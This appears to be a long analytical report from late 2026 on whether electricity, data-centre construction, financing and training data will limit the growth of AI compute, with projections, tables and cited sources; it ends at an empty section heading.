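The world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, used 485 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030. That would raise their share of the world's electricity from 1.7% to 2.8%, based on the global totals in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The IEA expects consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple in those five years, growing about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate of 50%. At the 2025 rate, it would increase more than sevenfold. The IEA's central projection therefore includes a slowdown, and the agency says bottlenecks in energy equipment and chipmaking make faster growth less likely.

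Forecasts of chip production imply much higher electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025, as much as New York State draws at peak demand. If the industry adds as many chips as Dylan Patel expects through 2029, capacity will reach about 275 GW. At 60% of full load, these data centres would use about 1,450 TWh a year, about 50% more than the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030. Either the IEA's projection is too low, or many of the chips will arrive late or sit unused until power is available.

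Some data centers can now draw more power than the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 MW on average. In November 2026, the biggest was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, whose computing hardware could draw about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business, had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. These figures leave out cooling, for which Epoch AI usually adds 20% to 40% at peak. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028.

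### Could AI use 40% of American electricity?

80,000 Hours estimates from chip sales that AI will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and cites other estimates of 3.5% to 8.4% as a check. Another tenfold increase would take AI's share to 40% or more. 80,000 Hours considers this possible, but only if the US builds a lot of power plants.

The highest of these, from the research organisation RAND, is a share of generating capacity, not of electricity used. American power plants could produce about 1,230 GW if they all ran at once, but the country uses about 480 GW on average. Data centres run day and night, so a small share of capacity can be a much larger share of the electricity used. In 2025, for example, Anthropic expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028. The table compares this with the 4% estimate, assuming that the US has 1,390 GW of capacity in 2028 and uses about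 4,450 TWh that year, and that AI data centres run at full load.

| US demand from AI | Average load | Share of generating capacity | Share of electricity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' 4% | 20 GW | 1.5% | 4% |
| Anthropic's estimate | 50 GW | 3.6% | 10% |
| Ten times 80,000 Hours' 4% | 200 GW | 15% | 40% |
| Ten times Anthropic's estimate | 500 GW | 36% | 98% |

Data centres don't always run at full load. At 60% load, Anthropic's estimate would come to about 6% of US electricity, and ten times that estimate to about 59%. Even so, 4% looks low for 2028, and the American grid could not support a tenfold increase from Anthropic's level within a few years. A report backed by the US Department of Energy projects that all US data centres will use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

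However, electricity use would grow more slowly than compute as chips become more efficient. If chips do 1.5 times as much work per unit of energy each year, a tenfold increase in compute over three years would only triple electricity use. AI's share would then rise from 4% to about 12%, or from 10% to about 30%.

AI companies can also build abroad. Forty per cent of US electricity is only about 5% of what the world will use in 2030, and the world adds more than half that much electricity every year. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates to have the computing power of 2 million H100s by the start of 2028, about twice as much as Abilene. Epoch AI's database also includes large sites in Malaysia, Indonesia, Portugal and China.

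Data centres can also generate power on site, usually from natural gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. This would cover a substantial part of Anthropic's 50 GW, but developers must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they need, because they have no grid to back them up when a turbine fails or demand jumps. When the IEA checked satellite images, developers had started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the planned American projects.

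Electricity prices are unlikely to stop AI companies. 80,000 Hours argues that they could pay two or three times as much for electricity, since it is a small part of their costs. The Abilene campus, which should draw about 1.2 GW, will cost well over $40 billion, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Spread over five years, $40 billion is $8 billion a year. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about $0.6 billion a year. Tripling the electricity price would raise the total by only about 15%, far less than the company would lose by leaving the campus idle for a year.

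### Getting power to the right place in time

The US has enough electricity overall, but Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School says in Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* that it lacks reliable capacity at the right place and time. A data centre needs power plants that can serve it at every hour, lines that can carry the power, and a substation big enough to deliver it. In Northern Virginia, many city-sized loads already depend on the same local grid. Developers therefore care most about how soon a site can get electricity for its chips, which CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls "speed-to-power".

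Much of the existing grid capacity is spare most of the time, because grids must meet demand on the hottest and coldest days. A data centre that can reduce its demand at those times is therefore much easier to connect. The IEA suggests that grid operators offer faster connections in return for this flexibility. It also expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Data centres need batteries anyway, because the demand of AI servers can swing by more than half of a site's capacity within a second.

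Equipment is also scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, which makes on-site gas a less certain way to avoid grid delays. The power density of AI servers grew elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and should quadruple by 2027, so manufacturers of transformers and power electronics will have to expand too. Some of this equipment depends on materials from a few producers, notably in China. 80,000 Hours adds that there may be too few skilled workers to build the power plants.

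Some developers avoid these delays by reusing old connections. Former cryptocurrency mines already have cooling and large grid connections, and several of their owners are converting them to AI data centers. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from a reactor that Constellation Energy plans to restart at Three Mile Island. Such sites are another one-time gain because their number is limited.

The queues for new grid connections are a poor guide to real demand. Akin Gump's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit* reports that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has received requests for about 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand, and that data centres make up about 90% of them. That is about 14 times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern,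 2026) reports that the state's chief utility regulator doesn't expect much of it to materialise. A 2025 law requires developers to show that they control their site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.

### Local opposition and the Texas pause

Residents near planned data centres worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, and often doubt that they will benefit. Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs in Abilene, but the Texas Tribune reported that about 100 people are needed to run the campus. Rents in the city have risen by nearly 50%, according to Kern. In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County in Northern Virginia voted to pause new data centre applications, the trade site DCD reported.

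Texas went further on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre applying to connect to ERCOT's grid and paused new connections until the audit was complete. ERCOT postponed its first joint review of large projects. The order did not ban construction statewide (Bavto, 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*). It didn't automatically affect existing data centres, and projects outside ERCOT's grid follow a different process.

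On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting With State*. The order mattered for projects with their own gas turbines, which don't have to wait for the grid but do need air permits. Two campaign groups said the agency still sent preliminary approvals for three such power projects within days, while Abbott's office said nobody had approved any permits.

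The agency resumed its reviews on 16 November, and the first new permit apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. ERCOT had received answers from 93% of 465 projects and planned to report its findings on 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027. She has promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

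The pause has had little effect on the compute available in 2026. Kern cites an Epoch AI estimate that the last two of Abilene's eight buildings came online around 1 November, while the pause was in force. Only projects that would open in 2028 or later are at risk. A few months' delay would matter little to them, but a moratorium of a year or more could push developers to other states or countries, where they would need new land, permits and grid connections.

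### Epoch AI's lead-time model

In 2025, Epoch AI published a model of how lead times could slow the growth of compute even without a fixed limit on electricity or chips. In this model, investors don't know how much more AI systems would earn with a thousand times as much compute, so paying for all of it at once would be extremely risky. They will therefore tend to expand in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and wait to see what the resulting products earn before paying for the next step.

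Each step takes longer than the last, because a larger expansion depends on things that take longer to build:

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
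| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

From these estimates, Epoch AI concludes that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It then applies this to OpenAI, which probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

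Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, but the delay is five years because the extra time accumulates. A rough reconstruction splits OpenAI's growth into 2.2-fold steps that would each take one year if lead times stayed the same. Each step adds log₁₀ 2.2, or 0.34 years, to the lead time, so the first step takes 1.34 years, the second 1.68 and the fifth 2.7. Five steps take about ten years instead of five and bring OpenAI close to $800 billion in 2035. By then, its compute would be growing only about 1.3-fold a year.

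The date depends heavily on how much time each tenfold increase adds. Later in the same article, Epoch AI estimates eight months rather than a year, and calls four months plausible too. In the reconstruction, eight months would move the date to about 2034 and four months to 2032.

The model also assumes that investors can't judge a product's value until it reaches customers, and that developers can't start the next expansion until they finish the last. Epoch AI acknowledges that better tests of AI systems could show their economic value sooner. Developers could also apply for permits before they have the money, or build much faster than usual. The first Colossus data centre took 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. The model describes a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of it.

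### What developers have built since 2025

So far, data centres have been built faster than the model suggests. When Epoch AI published the model, the largest known AI supercomputer needed about 300 MW. New Carlisle now has more than three times as much power for its computing hardware alone. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, at the short end of the model's estimates. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta to complete its Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects completion in 2028.

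Investors have also planned much further ahead than the model assumes. By May 2026, OpenAI's Stargate programme had plans for about 7 GW and over $400 billion of investment, according to Quartz (2026). That investment is about 27 times the value of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and Stargate's backers agreed to much of it before the first campus was complete. They can still cancel later sites if the first ones earn too little, so the plans are weaker evidence than finished buildings.

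Sites under construction are some evidence of a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in mid-2026 was due to have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, and the largest planned for January 2028 should have 3.7 million. That would be a doubling every ten months instead of every seven. These figures may overstate the slowdown, because Epoch AI only includes planned sites once construction has started, and a company that builds quickly could still finish a larger one by January 2028.

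Experience since 2025 provides little evidence about the model's longest lead times, those for new chip factories, because most factories now under construction won't open before 2028. 80,000 Hours notes that the gradual slowdown it expects after 2028 roughly matches Epoch AI's model and the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and OpenAI.

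## Whether revenue can pay for further growth

AI companies pay for chips, power and buildings years before customers pay for what the models do. Investors and older businesses such as advertising have covered the difference so far. Because investors can withdraw within weeks, money is a separate limit from the physical ones.

### The financing loop

AI developers spend money on compute to train better models and serve more customers. Revenue from those customers, or money from investors who expect larger revenue later, then funds the next round of compute. Investors' money alone can sustain this cycle for years. But for it to continue without ever more outside money, each dollar spent on compute must earn enough, and soon enough, to help pay for a larger round.

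How much is enough depends on how fast spending grows. Suppose a data centre earns the same amount in each of the five years after its owner pays for it, and the owner multiplies spending by a factor g every year. The owner can then fund everything from earnings if each dollar invested brings in at least this much a year, after running costs:

a = (g − 1) / (1 − g⁻⁵)

If spending stays level, each dollar invested in a data centre must earn 20 cents a year to pay for new spending, just enough to return the dollar over five years. The required amount rises to 47 cents if spending grows by 37% a year, and to 88 cents if it grows by 84%. A data centre can therefore be a good investment and still earn too little to pay for rapid growth. A company in that position could balance its books by growing more slowly.

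Revenue per megawatt roughly shows what compute earns in practice, and it is the best evidence that AI companies are not overspending. A data centre costs about $50 million per megawatt. At the usual rent of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, it brings in 20 to 30 cents a year for each dollar invested, which would support growth of at most 15%. SpaceX's $25 million to $40 million per megawatt comes to 50 to 80 cents, enough for growth of about 40% to 75%. Dylan Patel's best figure for Anthropic, roughly $50 million of revenue per megawatt, comes to a full dollar.

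All these amounts are before running costs, and Anthropic's revenue must also pay for research and staff. The highest rents reflect the current chip shortage, so they would probably fall if supply caught up.

### What companies spend and earn

Most of the money comes from four companies: Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Their capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. All four raised their plans for 2026 during the year:

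| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Some of this has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for instance, accounted for only about two-thirds of its spending in the third quarter. But the total leaves out large spenders such as Oracle and SpaceX. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies goes up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX alone plans to increase its spending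 from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster, from a much smaller base. It was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was $17 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That quarterly figure comes from documents Anthropic filed before going public in November. Multiplying it by four gives a run rate, or annualised revenue, of about $68 billion. The latest figure for OpenAI is less reliable. In September, Axios reported recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion a year, citing unnamed sources.

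However, Anthropic's growth slowed during 2026. Its revenue rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. Growing 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year. Anthropic also spends a smaller share of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. That share was 55% in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company roughly breaks even on operations, with an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its much larger net losses come mostly from an accounting charge that grows with the company's value.

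Breaking even on today's costs is easier than paying for the compute these companies have ordered. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments at $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Other totals are lower because they count different agreements. Daily Sabah reports over $500 billion with six partners, and The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, some of it conditional. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. Adding these figures would overstate the total, because a cloud company may order chips that an AI developer has already promised to rent.

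### Spending as a share of world output

80,000 Hours says that $10 trillion is just under 10% of world GDP, which suggests that world GDP is about $105 trillion. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 would then be 0.7% of world GDP. Replacing supply with GDP in the runway formula gives the time until that share reaches a given level. The table assumes that world GDP grows 5% a year in dollars, including inflation.

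| Yearly growth in spending | Years to 1% | Years to 3% | Years to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% (a trillion dollars in 2027) | 1.4 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 59% (Bank of America's upper estimate) | 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 84% (the third quarter of 2026) | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Bank of America may be counting other companies besides these four, in which case 59% is too high. At the latest growth rate, spending would reach 3% of world GDP around 2029 and 5% around 2030. If world GDP were $125 trillion, each date would be four to eight months later.

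Past investment booms give some idea of how much an economy can invest in one project. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner puts the Apollo programme at 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. He also estimates that private investment in British railways between 1841 and 1850 totalled about 40% of one year's British GDP, an average of 4% a year. These are shares of one country's GDP, whereas the four companies' 0.7% is a share of world output. Since the US produces roughly a quarter of world output, that 0.7% is equivalent to nearly 3% of American GDP, about seven times Apollo's peak share.

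If AI spending reached 1% of world output, it would equal about 4% of American GDP, the same share that railway spending averaged in its home economy. At 3% of world output, it would equal about 12% of American GDP, three times the railway average. Spending on that scale is conceivable, but American companies would have to raise much of the money abroad or earn it from AI.

Compute would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. If chips still improved 1.6-fold a year and prices held steady, 37% annual growth in spending would buy 2.2 times as much new compute each year as the year before. If spending grew only as fast as GDP, new compute would still grow about 1.7-fold a year, close to the pace that chip factories could support once AI's share of their capacity can rise no further.

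### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

The loop can pay for trillions of dollars of investment only if revenue can rise far enough. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI revenue has reached about $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually for over four years. If that continued, revenue would reach $10 trillion around 2030. Growth has also sped up, from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. At 5.5-fold a year, revenue would reach $10 trillion in about 2.7 years.

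If the reports about OpenAI are right, the two companies together already have revenue of nearly $140 billion a year. At the longer-term growth rate, they would reach $10 trillion only about four months sooner than if they started from $100 billion. But if revenue only doubled each year, growing from $100 billion to $10 trillion would take 6.6 years.

Todd calls $10 trillion an order-of-magnitude guess at what AI would earn if it could do most remote work. White-collar workers receive about 25% of world GDP in wages, so to earn that much, AI companies would have to collect the equivalent of about two-fifths of those wages. They might automate far more than two-fifths of the work and still earn less than $10 trillion, because automation makes the work cheaper and competition pushes prices down. Revenue could therefore fall short of the extrapolation even if AI became as capable as projected.

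A more serious objection is that revenue could stop growing once AI has automated the digital tasks that are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best where developers can check answers quickly, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy was right. If a programmer spends half the day writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster. Most office jobs include work that is long, vague or dependent on knowing colleagues and customers. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI stayed poor at such work, customers would eventually have little reason to buy more AI. Freely available models would catch up with the best ones and cut into profits, and investment would become much harder to justify.

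A hypothetical example shows how early that could happen. Suppose easily checked work accounts for a tenth of white-collar wages, or about $2.5 trillion, and AI companies can charge a fifth of that. Their revenue would level off at $500 billion, five times the figure 80,000 Hours starts from. Revenue would reach that level in about a year and a half if it tripled annually, and in less than a year at the 2026 pace. If the companies spent 55% of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in early 2026, that would be about $275 billion a year, far less than the trillion dollars the four large companies may invest in 2027.

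Todd replies that AI is also improving at messier work, from a lower starting point. Customers' spending is consistent with that. Existing customers of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, and the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year had grown from over 950 to more than 11,900. But much of the growth came from businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Revenue from easily checked tasks would rise just as steeply until most of them were automated, so we can't tell from these figures how much room for growth is left. Continued revenue growth well beyond $500 billion would be much better evidence against the objection.

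### Signs of strain in autumn 2026

The largest technology companies now invest more cash than their businesses generate. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $543 billion in operating cash and made $557 billion of capital investments, according to the Reuters analysis *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). This had not happened in any earlier year of the data, which go back to 2011. A year before, the companies had $143.5 billion left after capital investment. They have since cut share buybacks by 83%, and Amazon borrowed $48 billion in the third quarter.

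Investors reacted badly to some of these results. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, erasing about $500 billion in the worst trading day in its history, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Amazon's shares fell about 7%, while those of Microsoft, which still had cash to spare, rose about 4% after its report. AI spending was only part of the reason for the falls. Alphabet's search business had also slowed, and both Alphabet and Amazon had missed analysts' expectations. In late October the broader Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, was on course to lose more than $2 trillion that month, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

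Cloud companies that specialise in AI have no advertising or retail business to fall back on. CoreWeave planned to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, and in the third quarter it paid $846 million in interest and lost $709 million, according to figures from Fakti.bg. Its chief executive said it would not pursue growth at all costs. At IREN, another such company, net debt rose from $216 million to $4.4 billion, and shares fell 42% within a month.

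Altman has warned that several chipmakers are counting on the same customers. A related weakness is that suppliers fund some of their own customers. According to Fakti.bg, about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year may come from companies it has backed. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A chipmaker's full order book and a cloud company's rising sales therefore partly reflect the same few developers' ability to raise money, which makes them weaker evidence of demand than they look. Such deals can still be sound, since suppliers know the business and want their customers to grow.

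Capital was still available in November. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. The shares opened 34% higher. A separate sale to six technology companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, raised another $26 billion. Investors evidently still wanted to own a fast-growing AI developer, though they had become more doubtful about companies that pay for data centres in advance.

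Demand for cloud computing remained strong. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% in the third quarter, Microsoft's by 48% and Google's by 103%, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Microsoft said demand still exceeded supply. In October it lowered its 2026 spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies had delivered capacity late.

### Why the money could run out first

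If the four companies' spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would reach about $2.5 trillion in 2028. The cash generated by the five companies in the Reuters analysis grew by 29% over the past year, and at that rate it would reach about $1.2 trillion in 2028. Well over $1 trillion that year would have to come from lenders, shareholders or new AI revenue. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects them to borrow another $400 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24.

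Spending will probably grow more slowly than that. Yicai reports that S&P Global expects six large companies' cash flow after investment to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Even with this slower growth, investors must wait several years while interest rates and the value of older chips change. They can lose patience after a few disappointing quarters, long before the industry runs out of lithography machines or electricity.

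Long contracts could make such a loss of confidence spread. If Anthropic's commitments fell evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $163 billion in annual sales, 2.4 times its third-quarter run rate, which it could reach within a year at its recent pace of growth. If its revenue stalled at $68 billion, its compute bills would exceed its revenue, and Daily Sabah reports that it must pay for much of the capacity whether or not it uses it. Cloud companies that had borrowed to build for Anthropic would then be in trouble too. This is not imminent, because Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares, and only $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year.

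An interruption in growth caused by a lack of funding would be easier to reverse than one caused by physical shortages. The chips and buildings would still exist, and new owners could buy them cheaply and keep them running, much as trains kept running after British railway investment collapsed in the late 1840s. Lower rents for chips and buildings would help AI developers that still had cash. If their next models then earned more than expected, investors could return within months.

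The supply chain would recover more slowly. Memory makers stopped building factories after their losses in 2023, and that decision was still hurting buyers three years later. If chipmakers and their suppliers cancelled expansion plans during a slump, a year without funding could delay the growth of compute by two or three years. The damage would depend largely on whether the slump came before suppliers had finished the factories they are now building.

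## Whether training data will run out

AI developers also need data, which is harder to buy than chips or electricity. Language models have learned mostly from text that people posted online for their own purposes, and that text accumulates slowly. If developers use up the supply, extra compute will improve their models less than it used to, even if money and electricity are plentiful.

### Why larger training runs need more data

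Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. Pretraining takes about six operations for each parameter and each token:

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best results. Replacing N with D/20 gives

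D = √(20/6 × C)

Data therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs 10 times as many tokens. If all of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations had gone into pretraining, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens under this rule. A run 100 times larger would need about 410 trillion. When compute grows fivefold a year, the data needed grows about 2.2-fold. Actual datasets have grown slightly faster, by 2.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI. One likely reason is that developers often train smaller models on extra text because smaller models are cheaper to run.

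### How much text there is

The supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). For this estimate, they cite an earlier paper, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), whose current figures date from a June 2024 revision.

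The revised paper estimates that the web pages search engines can find contain about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but developers can use the same text several times. After adjusting for both, Villalobos and colleagues estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens and expect models to use all of it in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Training smaller models on roughly twice the usual amount of text would use up the stock a year earlier.

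Their 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The date moved because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train models as well as books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm. Better techniques could move it again, though probably not by much. If the amount of text used for training grows 2.2-fold a year, even a stock ten times larger would last only about three years longer.

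### Why sparse models need more

Many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Each token then takes less compute to process, so the best use of a given amount of compute involves more tokens. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) cites measurements showing that a model using one in eight of its parameters needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all of them, and that a model using one in 32 needs about six times as many. Nesov also starts from 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20, because Meta found 40 to be best for a large model in 2024.

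| Pretraining compute (operations) | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | One in 8 active, 120 tokens | One in 32 active, 240 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 100 trillion | 140 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 115 trillion | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

If compute grows fivefold a year, developers of the sparsest models in the table would run out of text about a year and a half sooner than developers of dense models that follow the 20-token rule. When text runs short, they could switch back to denser models, though these use compute less efficiently. Reinforcement learning, which now uses most of the training compute, also reduces the need for text. If pretraining gets only half of a run's compute, it needs about 30% fewer tokens.

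### Repeated text, images and video

The simplest response to a shortage is to reuse text. Nesov cites experiments in which training on the same text up to about five times worked nearly as well as using new text, and up to 15 times still helped somewhat. If the same held for the 36 to 40 trillion tokens used to train some 2025 models, repeating them five times would nearly match training on up to 200 trillion new tokens. However, the experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and a commenter on Nesov's post suspects that repeating much larger collections would add less because they already contain the same facts many times in different words.

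A model that sees the same examples too many times memorises them instead of learning general patterns. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which researchers limited this problem by penalising overly complex solutions and combining several models. They could then train a much smaller model to reproduce most of the benefit. Developers can also enlarge a model without giving it more text, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the gain would level off at the equivalent of about 100 times more compute, or just under three years of growth at the present rate.

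Images and video are another source of training data, but how much they add depends on how researchers convert them into tokens. Villalobos and colleagues count one image or one second of video as about 30 tokens, which gives 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. Adding these to the text on the indexed web would make the raw stock about four times as large and support 18 times more compute, which is less than two years of growth. Epoch AI later estimated that images and video could multiply the stock at least tenfold, enough for nearly three years. Both estimates assume that a token of video teaches a model as much as a token of text, which is doubtful. In 2025, models were still worse at answering questions about pictures than about text.

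Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps another 2,000 trillion tokens. Training on them would seriously violate users' privacy, and no single company has access to all of them.

### Synthetic data

Models can also write their own training text, and they can write enough of it. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on its own output can lose rare facts and unusual phrasing, and its text becomes more uniform with each round.

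Mixing in human text reduces this loss. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes another approach, which is to train a model to write new text that is faithful to human-written sources. Training on this new text can keep improving models after the original text has run out. But it mostly helps a model learn more from what people have already written, and it can't supply facts that nobody has recorded.

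### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs far less human text. According to Epoch AI, developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used perhaps tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, and the model generated trillions of tokens attempting the problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the method grew popular partly because it doesn't depend on people's opinions of each answer.

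In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each attempt did than the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the steps in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely.

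If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

### Whether this training creates new abilities

This weakness raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new or only makes them use existing abilities more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by letting models attempt each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models did better after reinforcement learning when given a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds.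 On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. The researchers also read some correct solutions to hard problems and found that most of the reasoning was valid, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

Cai and colleagues found much the same for ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five small models, it lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then added a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems that the model rarely or never solved, and trained it again. After three rounds, the share solved was 9.8 points higher than for the original models. This shows that training can raise the limit on what a model can solve, but the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning. Developers of the best models have no stronger AI to copy,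 so they have to pay human experts or let their own models spend longer on each solution.

According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), reinforcement learning can create new abilities by combining simpler ones the model already has. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The model can then do a task it almost never completed before, even though it has learned no new steps.

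For forecasting, reliability on long tasks matters more than whether one attempt in a million succeeds. The tests by Yue and Cai also used small models and much less training than the largest developers can afford. Nesov wrote in 2025 that there was no public evidence that this kind of training scaled far. Capabilities have kept rising quickly as developers scaled it up, which suggests that it scales further than he feared. It is much less clear how well the gains carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

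### Fields with fast and slow feedback

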